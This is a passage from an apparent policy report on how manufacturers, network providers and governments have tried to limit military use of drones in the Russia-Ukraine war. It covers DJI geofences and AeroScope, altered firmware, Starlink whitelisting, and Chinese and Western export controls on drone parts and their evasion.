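Activating a drone also leaves a record. Conflict Armament Research, a weapons-tracing organisation, traced nine of the Islamic State's drones. In several cases, someone bought the drone in one country and activated it in another before the group used it in Iraq or Syria. One came from an Indian website in August 2016, was activated in Britain that November, according to the records, and turned up soon afterwards in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar. Such records can help investigators find a supplier and perhaps prevent the next purchase, but they come too late to stop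 a drone that has already been used.

### DJI removes the hard blocks

DJI has since stopped blocking flights this way. A pilot who flies towards a military base now gets a warning and can carry on. DJI began replacing its no-fly zones with warnings in parts of Europe in January 2024. DJI (2025) announced the same change for the United States from 13 January 2025. That November, DJI (2025) extended it to all remaining markets and said it would close the service for unlocking zones in early 2026.

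DJI had respectable reasons. In the United States, a pilot could get instant official permission to fly near an airport and still have to wait for DJI to unlock the drone. DJI argued that such delays were unacceptable for police and rescue services. It also pointed out that regulators had more than a decade to make geofencing compulsory and chose not to. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirmed to Hunterbrook that it does not require manufacturers to include geofencing.

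On 9 January 2025, a DJI Mini damaged a firefighting aircraft over a wildfire in Los Angeles. Hunterbrook uses the accident to illustrate the danger of drones without a geofence, but DJI did not remove its American no-fly zones until four days later. The accident is better evidence that the old system was unreliable, particularly for temporary closures, which a drone needs an internet connection to receive.

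American regulators preferred Remote ID, a rule that makes drones broadcast what DJI describes as the equivalent of a licence plate. The rule is meant to let people fly and hold them responsible afterwards, which can work where the police are able to visit the pilot. DJI had been selling equipment for tracing drones to their pilots since 2017, and in Ukraine the people looking for pilots could attack them with artillery.

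### AeroScope in Ukraine

In DJI's AeroScope system, drones continually transmitted a signal with their identity, flight path and pilot's location, and a separate receiver picked it up. DJI's *Get The Facts* explains that the company sold receivers only to authorised users such as airports and prisons. DJI deliberately left the signal unencrypted so that receivers could process it easily.

In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's deputy prime minister Mykhailo Fedorov wrote to DJI's founder, Frank Wang. He said that Russian forces were using DJI products to guide missiles and had AeroScope receivers, taken from Syria, with a range of up to 50 kilometres (letter reproduced in DroneXL, 2022). He also complained that Russia used the receivers to find and attack Ukrainian drone operators (Fortune, 2022).

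The danger to pilots was real, though its extent is uncertain. A spokesman for a Ukrainian air-intelligence unit told C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication, that Russian forces could find the unit's operators and begin targeting them within five or six minutes. A military instructor said casualties were high at first because operators took too few precautions. Nobody gave a figure for deaths caused by AeroScope.

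Fedorov asked DJI to turn on AeroScope for Ukrainian users and to block drones that had been bought and activated in Russia, Syria or Lebanon. He also asked it to block every DJI drone in Ukraine that had been bought and activated elsewhere. That block would also have grounded any drone that a supporter abroad had activated before sending it to a Ukrainian unit.

DJI replied that it could not identify or locate users unless they sent it the data themselves. It offered to geofence the whole of Ukraine if the government formally asked. The geofence would have applied to every DJI drone there, "no matter who is flying them", and DJI warned that it might not stop all flights. The offer was a poor one for Ukraine because its own soldiers were using DJI drones to direct artillery against Russian tanks.

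DJI said that nobody could turn the signal off. C4ISRNET reports that this was false and that researchers had quietly shown this in 2018. In May 2022 Ukrainian operators obtained software that hid their drones from AeroScope. According to a Ukrainian officer and a drone researcher, the software did not work on drones that DJI produced from about June. DJI had a civilian reason to close the gap, since airports also need to detect drones whose pilots try to hide them. But the fix again exposed Ukrainian pilots to the risk of artillery strikes.

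In April 2022 a Ukrainian state agency wrote that DJI "helps the Russians in their attacks", and officials suggested that the company might have sabotaged Ukraine's AeroScope receivers. DJI called the allegations utterly false and attributed the faults to interrupted power and internet connections, according to DroneXL. The sabotage claim remains unproven. In 2023 researchers at CASA, a German cybersecurity centre, showed that practically anyone could read a pilot's location from the drone's signal with relatively simple methods, so Russia didn't need DJI's help to find pilots.

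DJI has acknowledged that other manufacturers learned to read the signal and sold their own receivers more widely. DJI began encrypting the signal in 2023, six years after introducing AeroScope. Encryption should keep strangers from reading it, but does not help against an army that already has a working receiver and the latest upgrade. AeroScope was useful to airports because it reported the pilot's location, which Russian gunners also wanted.

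### Altered firmware on both sides

DJI suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but its drones kept arriving through third parties. *Moving Targets* (Hambling, 2025) describes how DJI outpaced its competitors by making much of each drone itself, producing in large numbers and releasing better models every year. A military unit that found DJI's limits inconvenient would have struggled to find anything as good for the price, so removing them made more sense than switching drones.

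Both armies did this by altering the firmware, the software built into the drone. In July 2023 a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front started a Telegram channel, and within weeks had released altered firmware for DJI's Mavic 3. Shakirov reports in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that the altered drones ignored no-fly zones and limits on height and distance, and no longer appeared on AeroScope. They also coped better with false navigation signals.

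The group said it had altered more than 90,000 drones by August 2024, 200,000 by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May 2025. Samuel Bendett, an American analyst who follows Russian military technology, questioned the first figure and said it could not be verified. Shakirov considers the numbers plausible. They work out to about 500 drones a day across more than 400 service centres, or one or two a day at each.

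Russian military bloggers have since put the total above 400,000. Robotics Press' *400,000 Modified DJI Mavics in Ukraine Redefine the Western Procurement Risk Calculus* advises treating this figure only as an order of magnitude. All the figures come from people who benefit from sounding successful, and they count drones altered over several years, many of which must have crashed or been shot down. Even a tenth of the claimed total would mean that DJI's locks had failed on tens of thousands of drones.

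Less is known about the numbers on the Ukrainian side. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* says DJI drones used in the war are typically reprogrammed. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in radio and electronic warfare, told 112.ua that Mavic-type drones often failed under jamming in the past, but new firmware has let some last for months.

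In the first section's formula, h is the chance that a control holds. For a DJI lock, h is close to zero against an army with its own programmers and service centres, but it may be much higher against a single person who wants to fly over a prison. Once a skilled group packages its work for others, people without those skills can use it, and h falls for them too.

The Russian group seems to have understood this, because it kept tight control over its own firmware, which it did not publish. Service centres installed the firmware from special laptops that received updates from the group's servers, apparently to keep it away from civilians and Ukrainians. In July 2025 unidentified hackers broke into the servers and shut them down, and the group told the centres to stop using the laptops.

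Shakirov estimates that the pause could delay 500 to 560 drones a day while it lasted, though other altered firmware was available. Unlike DJI's locks, the Russian installations depended on a service, so the hackers could interrupt them all at once. But like DJI, the hackers apparently had no way to reach the drones that soldiers were already flying.

### Flight software that anyone can change

Many of the drones used in the war never had a manufacturer's lock to remove. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences reports that an overwhelming majority of the drones used by both sides rely on open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and copy. Hobbyists developed one such program, Betaflight, for small, agile drones. Another, ArduPilot, can also steer a drone along a planned route.

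If the volunteers who maintain ArduPilot added a geofence around every air base in the world, it would restrict only people who chose to keep it. The licence gives everyone the right to change the program, so anyone could remove the geofence or keep using an earlier copy. The project also cannot cut users off, because they do not need an account or a connection to a central server.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, and destroyed strategic bombers with small drones it had smuggled close to the bases in lorries. News reports said the drones ran ArduPilot, software that began as a hobby project.

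ArduPilot's developers have said they will not knowingly help anyone weaponize it. They can enforce this in their own forums and code by ignoring questions and rejecting contributions meant for weapons. This might delay a beginner, but not a security service with its own engineers. Open Robotics, which signed the robot makers' pledge, is in much the same position.

Open-source software also limits what DJI could achieve with a perfect lock. An army that could no longer alter a Mavic could use that software to build more of its own drones, though they might have worse cameras and need better pilots.

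### A lock on the provider's side

Armies have used Starlink terminals to connect their troops and to control drones. The terminals, whether on the ground or on a drone, exchange data with SpaceX's satellites, and SpaceX decides which terminals the network will serve. A user who alters a terminal still needs those satellites.

SpaceX has given Ukraine restricted access to Starlink since 2022. It limits service by location and has taken steps to stop Ukraine's military from using Starlink with drones, according to *Russian drones use Starlink, but Ukraine has plan to block their Internet*. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, spoke publicly about these steps in February 2023 and said SpaceX had never intended the service to be weaponized, but she did not explain exactly what the company had blocked. The restriction was evidently partial, since Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss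 of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military*, writes that Ukrainian forces still use Starlink at the front to direct drones.

Russian forces also obtained terminals, through third countries and the black market. SpaceX did not offer service in Russia, but Euromaidan Press (2026) explains that a smuggled terminal began working as it approached the Ukrainian border. Russian troops in occupied territory could so connect through coverage meant for Ukraine. Like DJI, SpaceX could not use a location limit to separate two armies in the same place. The Washington Times (2026) notes that a complete blackout was impossible because it would have cut off the Ukrainians as well.

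Reports of Russian soldiers using Starlink date from 2024, but according to Kolomychenko, it was its use on drones that finally prompted a response. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes how Starlink extended the reach of the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam that normally has a range of about 30 kilometres. A terminal on board let Russian operators control the drone in real time at much greater distances and made jamming less effective. In January 2026 they were using it to attack vehicles on a major supply road as far as 100 kilometres behind the front.

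SpaceX and Ukraine responded in two steps. By 31 January, terminals in Ukraine were losing their connection when they moved faster than a set speed, reported by The Insider as 90 kilometres an hour. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* explains that this was a little below the cruising speed of the fixed-wing drones that Russia had been equipping with Starlink. On 1 February, in a post quoted by TechSpot, SpaceX's chief executive Elon Musk wrote that the steps against unauthorised Russian use seemed to "have worked".

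The speed limit did not affect terminals in trenches and command posts, so Ukraine drew up a whitelist of approved terminals. Soldiers submitted their terminals' details through DELTA, a military information system, while civilians and companies used public service centres or a government website. SpaceX then disconnected terminals in Ukraine that were not on the list. Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced the scheme on 2 February. Four years earlier he had asked DJI to separate friendly drones from hostile ones, and DJI had said it did not have the data. This time his own government supplied the data, and SpaceX could act on it.

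### What Russian forces lost, and for how long

Russian troops reported mass failures from 4 and 5 February. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Fedorov, called the failures a "disaster" for Russian forces and said that assaults had stopped in many areas. Andrey Medvedev, a Moscow politician and broadcasting executive, wrote of "a hellish mess", and Russian soldiers appealed publicly for money to buy radio equipment. A pro-Ukrainian partisan group claimed that Russian units had lost contact with each other and killed 12 of their own men, but The War Zone could not verify this.

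These accounts date from the first days and mostly come from people with a reason to exaggerate. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, reported on 10 February that Russian communications had deteriorated, but it also described Russian advances in the city of Kostiantynivka and around Kupiansk. Later that month, Kolomychenko concluded that Russia faced slower communications and trouble transmitting video from drones, but "not the collapse of command systems". Russian units still had military radios and fibre-optic cables.

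Ukrainian forces then counterattacked. Euromaidan Press reports that they retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February and links this to the cut-off. The timing fits, but Russia had also disrupted its own communications, so it is hard to say how much of the advance to credit to SpaceX. On 10 February Russia's internet censor began slowing Telegram, which many Russian units used to pass on coordinates and organise air defence. The authorities then agreed to postpone the restriction in the war zone.

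The effect on long-range drone attacks is easier to link to the cut-off, because controlling drones at those distances had depended on Starlink. A Ukrainian military spokesman said on 17 February that Russian forces around Zaporizhzhia were launching fewer strikes with small piloted drones and more with glide bombs. The Institute for the Study of War noted that Rubikon, the Russian drone unit that had publicised its strikes on the supply road, stopped giving the locations of its attacks after 4 February. Rubikon may have had fewer distant strikes to show, though it could have had other reasons for withholding the locations.

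The glide bombs were one substitute. Russia could also link some of its larger drones in a chain that relays signals from one to the next, and it was testing a communications system carried high in the atmosphere. None of these was as good as Starlink. A chain, for instance, requires many drones in the air at once. The institute expected Russia to need at least half a year to recreate some of what it had lost, and a Ukrainian drone commander gave a similar estimate. Both forecasts were made within weeks of the cut-off, and Russian forces had already begun looking for ways to get back onto the network.

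A delay of that length is a considerable success for a control on a commercial product. In the formula, h was high because SpaceX owned the network, and r (the share of blocked users who switch to a substitute) was low for a time because no other system available to Russia's front-line troops offered the same speed and coverage. For DJI's locks, h is low because armies can remove them, and r is high because armies can also build other drones.

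The restrictions affected Ukrainians too. A Ukrainian soldier told Politico, in remarks quoted by The War Zone, that unregistered Ukrainian military terminals had lost their connections. Officials updated the whitelist only once a day at first, so a unit that had registered might still have to wait. Beskrestnov told bne IntelliNews that problems arose only where people had not registered in time, but a unit at the front that failed to do so could lose its main means of communication. The speed limit also applied to Ukraine's own drones.

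### Who should hold the switch?

A company that can disconnect an invading army can also disconnect the army defending against it. Musk has confirmed that in 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. SpaceX's restrictions on drones in 2023 also affected Ukraine. In both cases a private company limited what an army could do, and Ukraine's voters and courts had no say.

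DJI has faced a milder version of the complaint. Jason Schultz, a law professor at New York University, told Vice that a geofence lets the manufacturer, rather than the owner, decide whether to break a rule. Vice also worried that a company that closes Iraq and Syria to its drones might later close the airspace over a protest at a government's request. In 2022 Ukraine seemed to fear that DJI had a hidden way to switch off its drones. Fedorov claimed in his letter that all DJI products had been switched off during "war in Georgia". The example is odd because Russia and Georgia fought in 2008 and DJI unveiled its first Phantom in 2013.

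A company that runs a communications network in a war zone affects the war whether it leaves the service on or cuts it off. Russian troops used Starlink for more than a year before SpaceX cut them off, and if SpaceX was neutral during that time, its neutrality helped the invading army. Musk wrote in February 2024 that "Starlink satellites will not close the link in Russia", but that restriction did not stop Russian troops from using the service in occupied Ukraine, where the network did not distinguish Ukrainian terminals from smuggled ones.

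It can, however, make the decision less personal. The 2026 whitelist improved on the earlier restrictions in this respect. The affected country's government asked for it, officials announced the rules, and a soldier whose terminal stopped working knew where to register it. The state took responsibility for deciding who was a legitimate user, which SpaceX was badly placed to judge. This arrangement is harder to justify where a government might use the register to disconnect journalists or opponents.

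Even with the whitelist, Ukraine still depends on SpaceX, which controls the network and could change the terms. Providers that cut off an army also risk retaliation. After the cut-off, Vladimir Solovyov, a prominent Russian television host, suggested attacking the factories that make Starlink terminals, or the satellites. An army that doesn't want to depend on a company's decisions has to build its own system. Russia is now trying to do this with Rassvet, a constellation of low-orbit satellites that SpaceX would not be able to switch off.

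## Refusing to sell and controlling exports of drones and parts

SpaceX could cut off Russian troops because their terminals still needed its network. The maker of a drone motor or engine can't cut it off remotely after the sale, so it can keep the part from an army only by stopping it before it arrives. A company can refuse to sell and a state can refuse an export licence, but both measures fail when someone who already has the goods resells them.

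The war in Ukraine has tested both sales refusals and export controls, because the two armies buy many of the same Chinese drones and parts. These measures have raised prices, caused delays and pushed buyers towards middlemen, but both armies have kept getting more drones. Ukraine also fears that rules which treat the two sides alike harm its forces more than Russia's.

### DJI suspends sales to both sides

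On 26 April 2022, two months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, DJI suspended its business in both countries. It was the first Chinese company to pull out of Russia publicly, according to *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia* (Gordon, 2022). A spokesman said DJI wanted "to help ensure no one uses our drones in combat" and was not making a statement about any country. In its formal announcement, reproduced in *DJI in Russia and Ukraine* (Magill, 2022), DJI said it was "internally reassessing compliance requirements" and would stop doing business in both countries for the time being.

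DJI was also under commercial pressure. In March MediaMarkt, Europe's largest electronics retailer, had stopped selling DJI's products after Ukraine accused DJI of helping Russia. Earlier in April DJI had published a policy on military use. It said it did not sell its products for military use, did not service any it had identified as military, opposed attaching weapons to them and refused to adapt them for armies. On paper, this went further than the pledge the robot makers signed six months later, which allowed them to sell unarmed robots to armies.

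The suspension applied only to DJI's own business, and dealers in other countries still had drones to sell. *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how Ukrainian soldiers and civilians ran their own networks for buying drones, which had to compete with Russian ones. A Ukrainian drone operator told Tollast that in late 2022 Ukraine tried to buy Chinese drones through a third country, but the Russians outbid it.

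Figures for what each army obtained after the halt are patchy. *Why China's UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine's Negotiating Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts Ukraine's purchases in 2023 at 60 percent of DJI's global production of Mavics. If that is right, 40 percent was left for Russia and all civilian customers. The nearest figure for Russia is an unverified claim by the volunteers who alter DJI's firmware that they had modified 250,000 drones by May 2025. Tollast estimates that the use of all types of drone on both sides grew from tens of thousands a month in 2022 to hundreds of thousands a month in 2024.

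We can't tell from these numbers how many more DJI drones would have arrived without the halt. But the halt clearly did not achieve the aim the spokesman had given, and price and availability help explain why. In 2022 the Golden Eagle, an American drone with a good thermal camera, cost $14,800. A DJI Mavic with a somewhat less sensitive thermal camera cost about $5,000, and was still cheaper after a middleman had added a large markup. Ukraine received only 215 Golden Eagles, in two shipments, and US arms-export rules complicated its purchases of Western drones.

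### How an export control works

A state can do more than a company, because it can stop other people's shipments at the border. It starts with a control list, which describes goods by their technical features so that renaming a product does not remove it from the list. For example, China's current drone rules are in the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号* (2026), or Notice 49, which took effect on 18 November 2026. The list includes autopilots designed for drones, drones that can fly out of their operator's sight for three hours or more, and drone engines above a certain power.

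Anyone exporting a listed item has to apply to the ministry for a licence. Officials then look at the end user, the person or organisation that will finally have the goods, and at what that user says they are for. At the border, the exporter declares the item's technical features and marks it as controlled.

The notice also addresses some obvious ways around the list. Exporters must declare goods that fall just short of a limit and those that meet the limits but are supposedly for another purpose. Customs officers can hold a shipment while they question its declaration, but only if something makes them suspicious, and they cannot open every crate.

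A list of controlled goods always leaves something out, so many states add a catch-all rule. It covers unlisted goods when the exporter knows, or has good reason to suspect, that the buyer will use them for a forbidden purpose. China's July 2024 ban on exporting drones for military purposes, which Kyiv Post reports, works similarly. Such a rule depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer, and someone buying for an army has a strong reason to lie.

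Re-export is the hardest stage to control, because the goods have left the country. Under Notice 49, China threatens to hold people responsible for illegal resale or diversion, but its inspectors cannot search a warehouse in Dubai. The United States tries to control goods abroad with "foreign direct product" rules, which require an American licence for some goods that companies make abroad with American technology. It also keeps an Entity List of companies it considers a threat, and suppliers need a licence to ship goods to them. Kyiv Independent reports that the US once added 42 Chinese companies to the list over support for Russia's military. Sanctions, a separate tool, can freeze a company's assets and ban all dealings with it.

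States also relax controls when they think customers can easily buy elsewhere. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department eased licensing for civilian drones that can fly for less than an hour. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* justifies the change by citing these drones' "broad foreign availability", the test for substitutes described in the first section. China's notice makes a similar concession for drones that can fly for at least half an hour but less than three hours, requiring exporters only to register the details before each shipment. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, quotes a Chinese magazine editor who says such drones have become common in farming and power-line inspection.

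Both decisions make commercial sense. They also mean that some of the lightest controls apply to the camera drones soldiers use to scout and drop grenades, which typically fly for about half an hour. Stricter rules apply to larger drones, certain parts, software and technical knowledge. Software and knowledge can cross a border without passing through customs, and this problem is even greater for AI models.

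### China tightens its rules

China first restricted exports of long-range drones weighing more than 7 kilograms in 2023. From 1 September 2024 it also restricted parts, which CSIS lists as flight controllers, carbon frames, motors, radio modules and navigation cameras. Parts matter because Ukraine and Russia now assemble most of their small attack drones themselves. China said it was trying to keep its drones out of warfare.

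China has also had other motives for restricting exports. Tollast reports that it held back batteries from Skydio, an American drone maker, in December 2024. It has also restricted germanium, which manufacturers need for thermal cameras, and closely checks Ukraine's purchases of the strong magnets used in drone motors. Kyiv Post described Chinese restrictions as partly retaliation for American tariffs and limits on advanced chips. A state that controls most of the world's supply can use the same licensing system to keep drones out of a war or to pressure a trade rival, and outsiders often can't tell which it is doing.

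China's November 2026 update to its export controls matters most for Russia's long-range attack drones. At a factory in the Alabuga economic zone, Russia builds its own version of the Shahed, an Iranian drone designed to fly into its target and explode. The Shahed depends on engines and electronics that manufacturers also sell for civilian use. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) reports that some of the engines on China's updated list go into these drones. The rules took effect on the day Vladimir Putin arrived in Shenzhen for talks with Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

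Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's presidential commissioner for sanctions, thanked China and said Ukraine had given it details of the parts and their manufacturers. But BlackSeaNews' *Китай обмежив експорт компонентів для дронів* names several Chinese parts missing from China's list, including navigation modules, stabilised cameras and antennas that resist jamming. Vlasiuk said the rules covered only part of what mattered for Russian weapons, "but it is a start".

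Listed parts can still leave China with a licence (Vivdych, *Licensed, not banned*, 2026). A ministry spokesperson promised to approve applications that meet the requirements (Xinhua, *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items*, 2026). The effect on Russia therefore depends on which licences Chinese officials grant and how hard they look for smuggled goods. The rules are less than three weeks old, so it is too soon to see a difference in the wreckage of Russian drones.

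### What the Chinese rules did to supply

The earlier controls have had longer to take effect. By June 2025, prices for Chinese drone parts had doubled and many manufacturers, especially those exporting in small volumes, struggled to get licences, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by DroneXL (2025). Hobbyists and commercial pilots around the world also paid more.

The controls hampered Ukraine's drone makers but did not cripple them. In October 2025 the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence think tank, found that they still relied overwhelmingly on Chinese parts, as FDD's *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine’s Surging Drone Industry* (2025) reports. A year later *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, similarly concluded that the controls had caused delays, raised costs and driven Ukrainian companies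 to intermediaries in third countries, but had not stopped the flow of parts.

China has tried to close some of these routes. The German broadcaster ntv reported in 2025 that China was blocking shipments of parts to Poland and the Baltic states. UNN's *China restricts drone component supplies to Ukraine* quotes Yuriy Lomikovsky, who co-founded a network of defence companies, as saying that China did so "because it knows that they will end up here, in Ukraine". Euromaidan Press' *China blocks Ukraine’s last drone supply route after flooding Russia* said, prematurely, that Ukraine's long-range strikes had an "expiration date". Ukrainian customs records for 2026 still list many parts arriving from Poland and the Czech Republic, and the Associated Press thinks it very likely that Chinese factories made them.

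In the customs data that ABC News published, China's direct share of Ukraine's drone-part imports fell from nearly 90 percent in early 2024 to 28 percent between January and August 2026. Some of that fall comes from this rerouting, which changes the paperwork but not where the parts are made.

Ukraine has, however, reduced some of its dependence on Chinese parts. Three years ago the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy bought nearly 90 percent of the components for its attack drones from China, and its founder now says that 70 to 80 percent come from Ukraine. Fulco's *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* also describes a drastic reduction in this dependence since 2022. China can't withhold parts that Ukraine makes itself. Local production also has a military advantage, since a Ukrainian factory can redesign a part in days, while a change can take months to go through foreign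 suppliers.

The remaining parts are harder to replace. Ukraine can assemble batteries but has to import the cells, and it designs thermal cameras around foreign sensors and lenses. An executive at TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian arms maker, estimated that switching entirely to Western suppliers could raise costs by as much as 60 percent and cut production by a similar amount. Tollast found that some non-Chinese components cost up to ten times as much. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (August 2026) reported that Kyiv had secured a European Union exemption to keep buying Chinese components.

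Russia seems to have had less trouble than Ukraine getting parts from China. Bloomberg's sources, cited by The Moscow Times, said that China supplies nearly 90 percent of the critical technology Russia obtains despite Western sanctions, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Tollast writes that China is tightening controls on Ukraine while more parts flow to Russia and Russian assembly lines get Chinese help. *China says it didn't start the war* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an allegation that a Chinese state-owned firm shipped 46 tons of carbon fibre, enough for 1,300 attack drones, to a Russian factory under sanctions.

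Even Russian buyers have had to go through middlemen and pay high prices. The investigative group Nordsint (2026) and The Insider studied sales of fibre-optic cable, which lets a pilot steer a drone without a radio link that the enemy could jam. A salesman at a Tianjin textile trading company quoted $28 a kilometre, valid for one hour, and later raised the price to $34. According to The Insider's data, the company shipped more than $10 million of goods to Russia in the first three months of 2025, all declared as bicycles and bicycle parts. The salesman blamed the price on a chaotic market and "the current tense international situation", so export controls may explain only part of it.

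### Western parts in Russian drones

Western countries cannot control what China makes, but they can try to keep their own components out of Russian weapons. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS, 2025) counts 39 countries in the coalition that coordinates these controls. By January 2024, its members and others had imposed more than 16,000 restrictions on Russia.

In 2023 the United States and the European Union extended their export controls to cheap, widely traded goods such as ball bearings and electronic components, because Russia and Iran wanted them for drones and missiles. They also helped draw up a Common High Priority List of the items Russia needs most for its weapons. *The Cat's Out of the Bag*, a study by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks arms proliferation, notes that the volume of trade in such goods makes the controls hard to apply.

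Investigators check the results by taking recovered drones apart and recording the maker, markings and serial number of each component. According to counts published by Vlasiuk, a Shahed from 2023 contained more than 60 foreign components, including 38 American and 11 Chinese, and one from 2025 contained more than 100, including 38 American and 29 Chinese. Another 19 parts in the 2025 drone bore Swiss names, but Vlasiuk said they also came from China, according to Ukrinform's *Presidential Envoy*.

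By these figures, the American share fell from at most 63 percent to at most 38 percent, while the number of American components did not change. Vlasiuk still saw progress, because the American parts in the newer drone came from lesser-known manufacturers and the drone had fewer high-quality components overall.

Such counts need careful reading, partly because Vlasiuk's job is to argue for stricter controls. Euromaidan Press' *Russia uses three distinct turboprop Shahed drone variants* gives another of his October 2025 totals, 294 imported components in the version built at Alabuga, about 120 of them from China. Two Shaheds from the same year are unlikely to differ that much, so the investigators may have counted differently, perhaps by type of part in one case and by individual piece in the other. A count also gives a resistor the same weight as a navigation chip.

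The dates on the parts are more informative than the totals, because old components might come from stocks that Russia bought before the controls, but new ones must have got past them. Two reports of new parts are strong evidence that supply continues. Euromaidan Press' *German, Japanese, Swiss, American, Taiwanese, British — all 2025-made parts* covers parts from six places, all made in 2025. Militarnyi's *US Components Found in Shahed Drones Within Months of Production* describes American parts that went from the factory to a Russian drone in less than a year.

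### The Garpiya's engines

The Garpiya, a Russian attack drone modelled on the Shahed, depends on a foreign piston engine that several governments have tried to keep from Russia. Limbach, a small German company, designed the engine, called the L550E. The Wisconsin Project's study describes how control over it was lost in stages.

Iran probably acquired as many as 34 of the engines in 2005 and 2006 through front companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan, which falsified the export paperwork. By March 2011 an Iranian company was advertising copies. In December 2011 Limbach's owners sold the firm to a businessman in Germany who came from Xiamen, China. A sister company, Xiamen Limbach, opened in China in 2012, and in 2017 a Chinese company bought the German firm outright.

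The engine was not advanced, and the first sale may not have worried anyone. But the know-how to make it could now pass between companies in the same group. German officials could still refuse a licence to export the engines, but a refusal no longer mattered much if a factory in Xiamen could make the same ones.

In the second half of 2023, the Russian state arms maker Kupol began building the Garpiya drone with components bought directly from China. It bought the engines from Xiamen Limbach through intermediaries. Reuters revealed the arrangement in September 2024. The United States sanctioned Xiamen Limbach and other suppliers in October, and the European Union followed in December.

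Reuters' *Chinese engines, shipped as ‘cooling units’, power Russian drones used in Ukraine* (2025) reports that a new company, Beijing Xichao, then began supplying the L550E. The report draws on contracts, invoices, customs papers and three European security officials. The engines went to a Russian front company and then to a second Russian firm, which delivered them to Kupol. The contract between that second firm and Kupol specified that shipping documents would list the engines as cooling units because the engines were sensitive. According to the officials, this let the engines leave China without alerting the authorities there.

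The arrangement evaded every part of an export control. Kupol had been under EU sanctions since 2022 and American sanctions since 2023, so front companies hid that it was the end user. The false label hid the engine from anyone checking shipments against a control list. Sanctions on Xiamen Limbach did not apply to Xichao, a little-known company, though Reuters could not establish how Xichao obtained the engines. Two Chinese airlines, one of them the country's largest, carried drone components to Russian companies that were already under sanctions.

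An internal Kupol document shows that this did little to slow production. Kupol made 2,000 Garpiyas in 2024 and signed a contract for more than 6,000 in 2025, of which it had delivered over 1,500 by April. Ukrainian military intelligence separately estimated that Russia was using about 500 a month, or 6,000 a year. The officials who helped Reuters would not be named and asked it to withhold some details, but the two figures support each other. Kupol may have paid more for its engines after the sanctions, but it evidently did not run short of them.

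China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the exports and that China controls dual-use goods under its own laws. It said it opposes sanctions that the UN Security Council has not authorised. If the labels deceived Chinese customs, the ministry may really have been unaware of the exports. The labels also suggest that putting an engine on a control list is not enough to stop its export, since the people shipping these engines already thought they had something to hide.

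The Wisconsin Project recommends sanctioning owners as well as companies. When its study appeared, neither Congming Chen, who controls Xiamen Limbach, nor the parent company was under sanctions. The parent company had set up another Limbach business in Xi'an shortly before the sanctions on Xiamen Limbach. The Wisconsin Project also recommends that governments examine foreign takeovers of firms that make this kind of ordinary dual-use product. It acknowledges that stricter rules in 2012 might only have delayed production in China, but that delay could also have held back Iran's drones.

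### Where controls have worked

The best evidence of success concerns Dutch components, which had become much rarer in Shaheds by May 2026. In RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Shahed drones increasingly rely on Chinese parts* (2026), Vlasiuk credits work with regulators and with NXP, a Dutch chipmaker. STMicroelectronics, another European chipmaker, received about 50 serial numbers of parts from Russian weapons, but Vlasiuk complained that it dismissed the parts as small and no great problem. Manufacturers can use serial numbers to trace the distributor who sold a part, and so close supply routes that customs officers would otherwise miss.

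Law enforcement has also had some results. In one year, American agencies uncovered and shut down more than a dozen schemes that had been sending Russia components worth millions of dollars. Finnish and Ukrainian investigators coordinated criminal cases in both countries and concluded one. Prosecution remains uneven. In Bloomberg's *Ukraine Raises Alarm Over Foreign Parts in Russian Drones* (2025), Vlasiuk said the EU's system was showing weaknesses because each member state enforces it separately. Ukraine itself still has no law that makes breaking sanctions a crime.

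Closing a scheme stops it only until somebody registers another company, and buyers can quickly look for new suppliers. Anthropic has reported that a Russian buyer used its AI model Claude to help find goods. Still, every new route takes time to set up, and each middleman wants a share of the money. In the first section's formula, Western controls probably stop a fair number of individual purchases (h), but most of the blocked buyers find a Chinese part instead (r).

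Worse parts can make a drone worse, but nobody has published figures on whether the newer Shaheds fail more often or miss by more, so it is hard to say how much the loss of Dutch chips affected them. The parts in missiles have changed less than those in drones. Vlasiuk said that the missiles Russia fired in spring 2026, some of them newly made, still contained a significant share of Western components.

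China's export controls matter more now that Russia has switched to Chinese parts. When Russia could choose between American, European and Chinese components, strict Chinese controls would have led its buyers to Western suppliers. Nearly nine-tenths of the restricted technology now comes from China, and Russia would struggle to replace it, so China could do more to limit Russian drone production than Western governments have.

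### Import bans have a different purpose

Governments also restrict Chinese drones and robots by blocking imports. On 29 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates communications equipment, banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, citing national security. AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that Beijing quickly accused the United States of protectionism.

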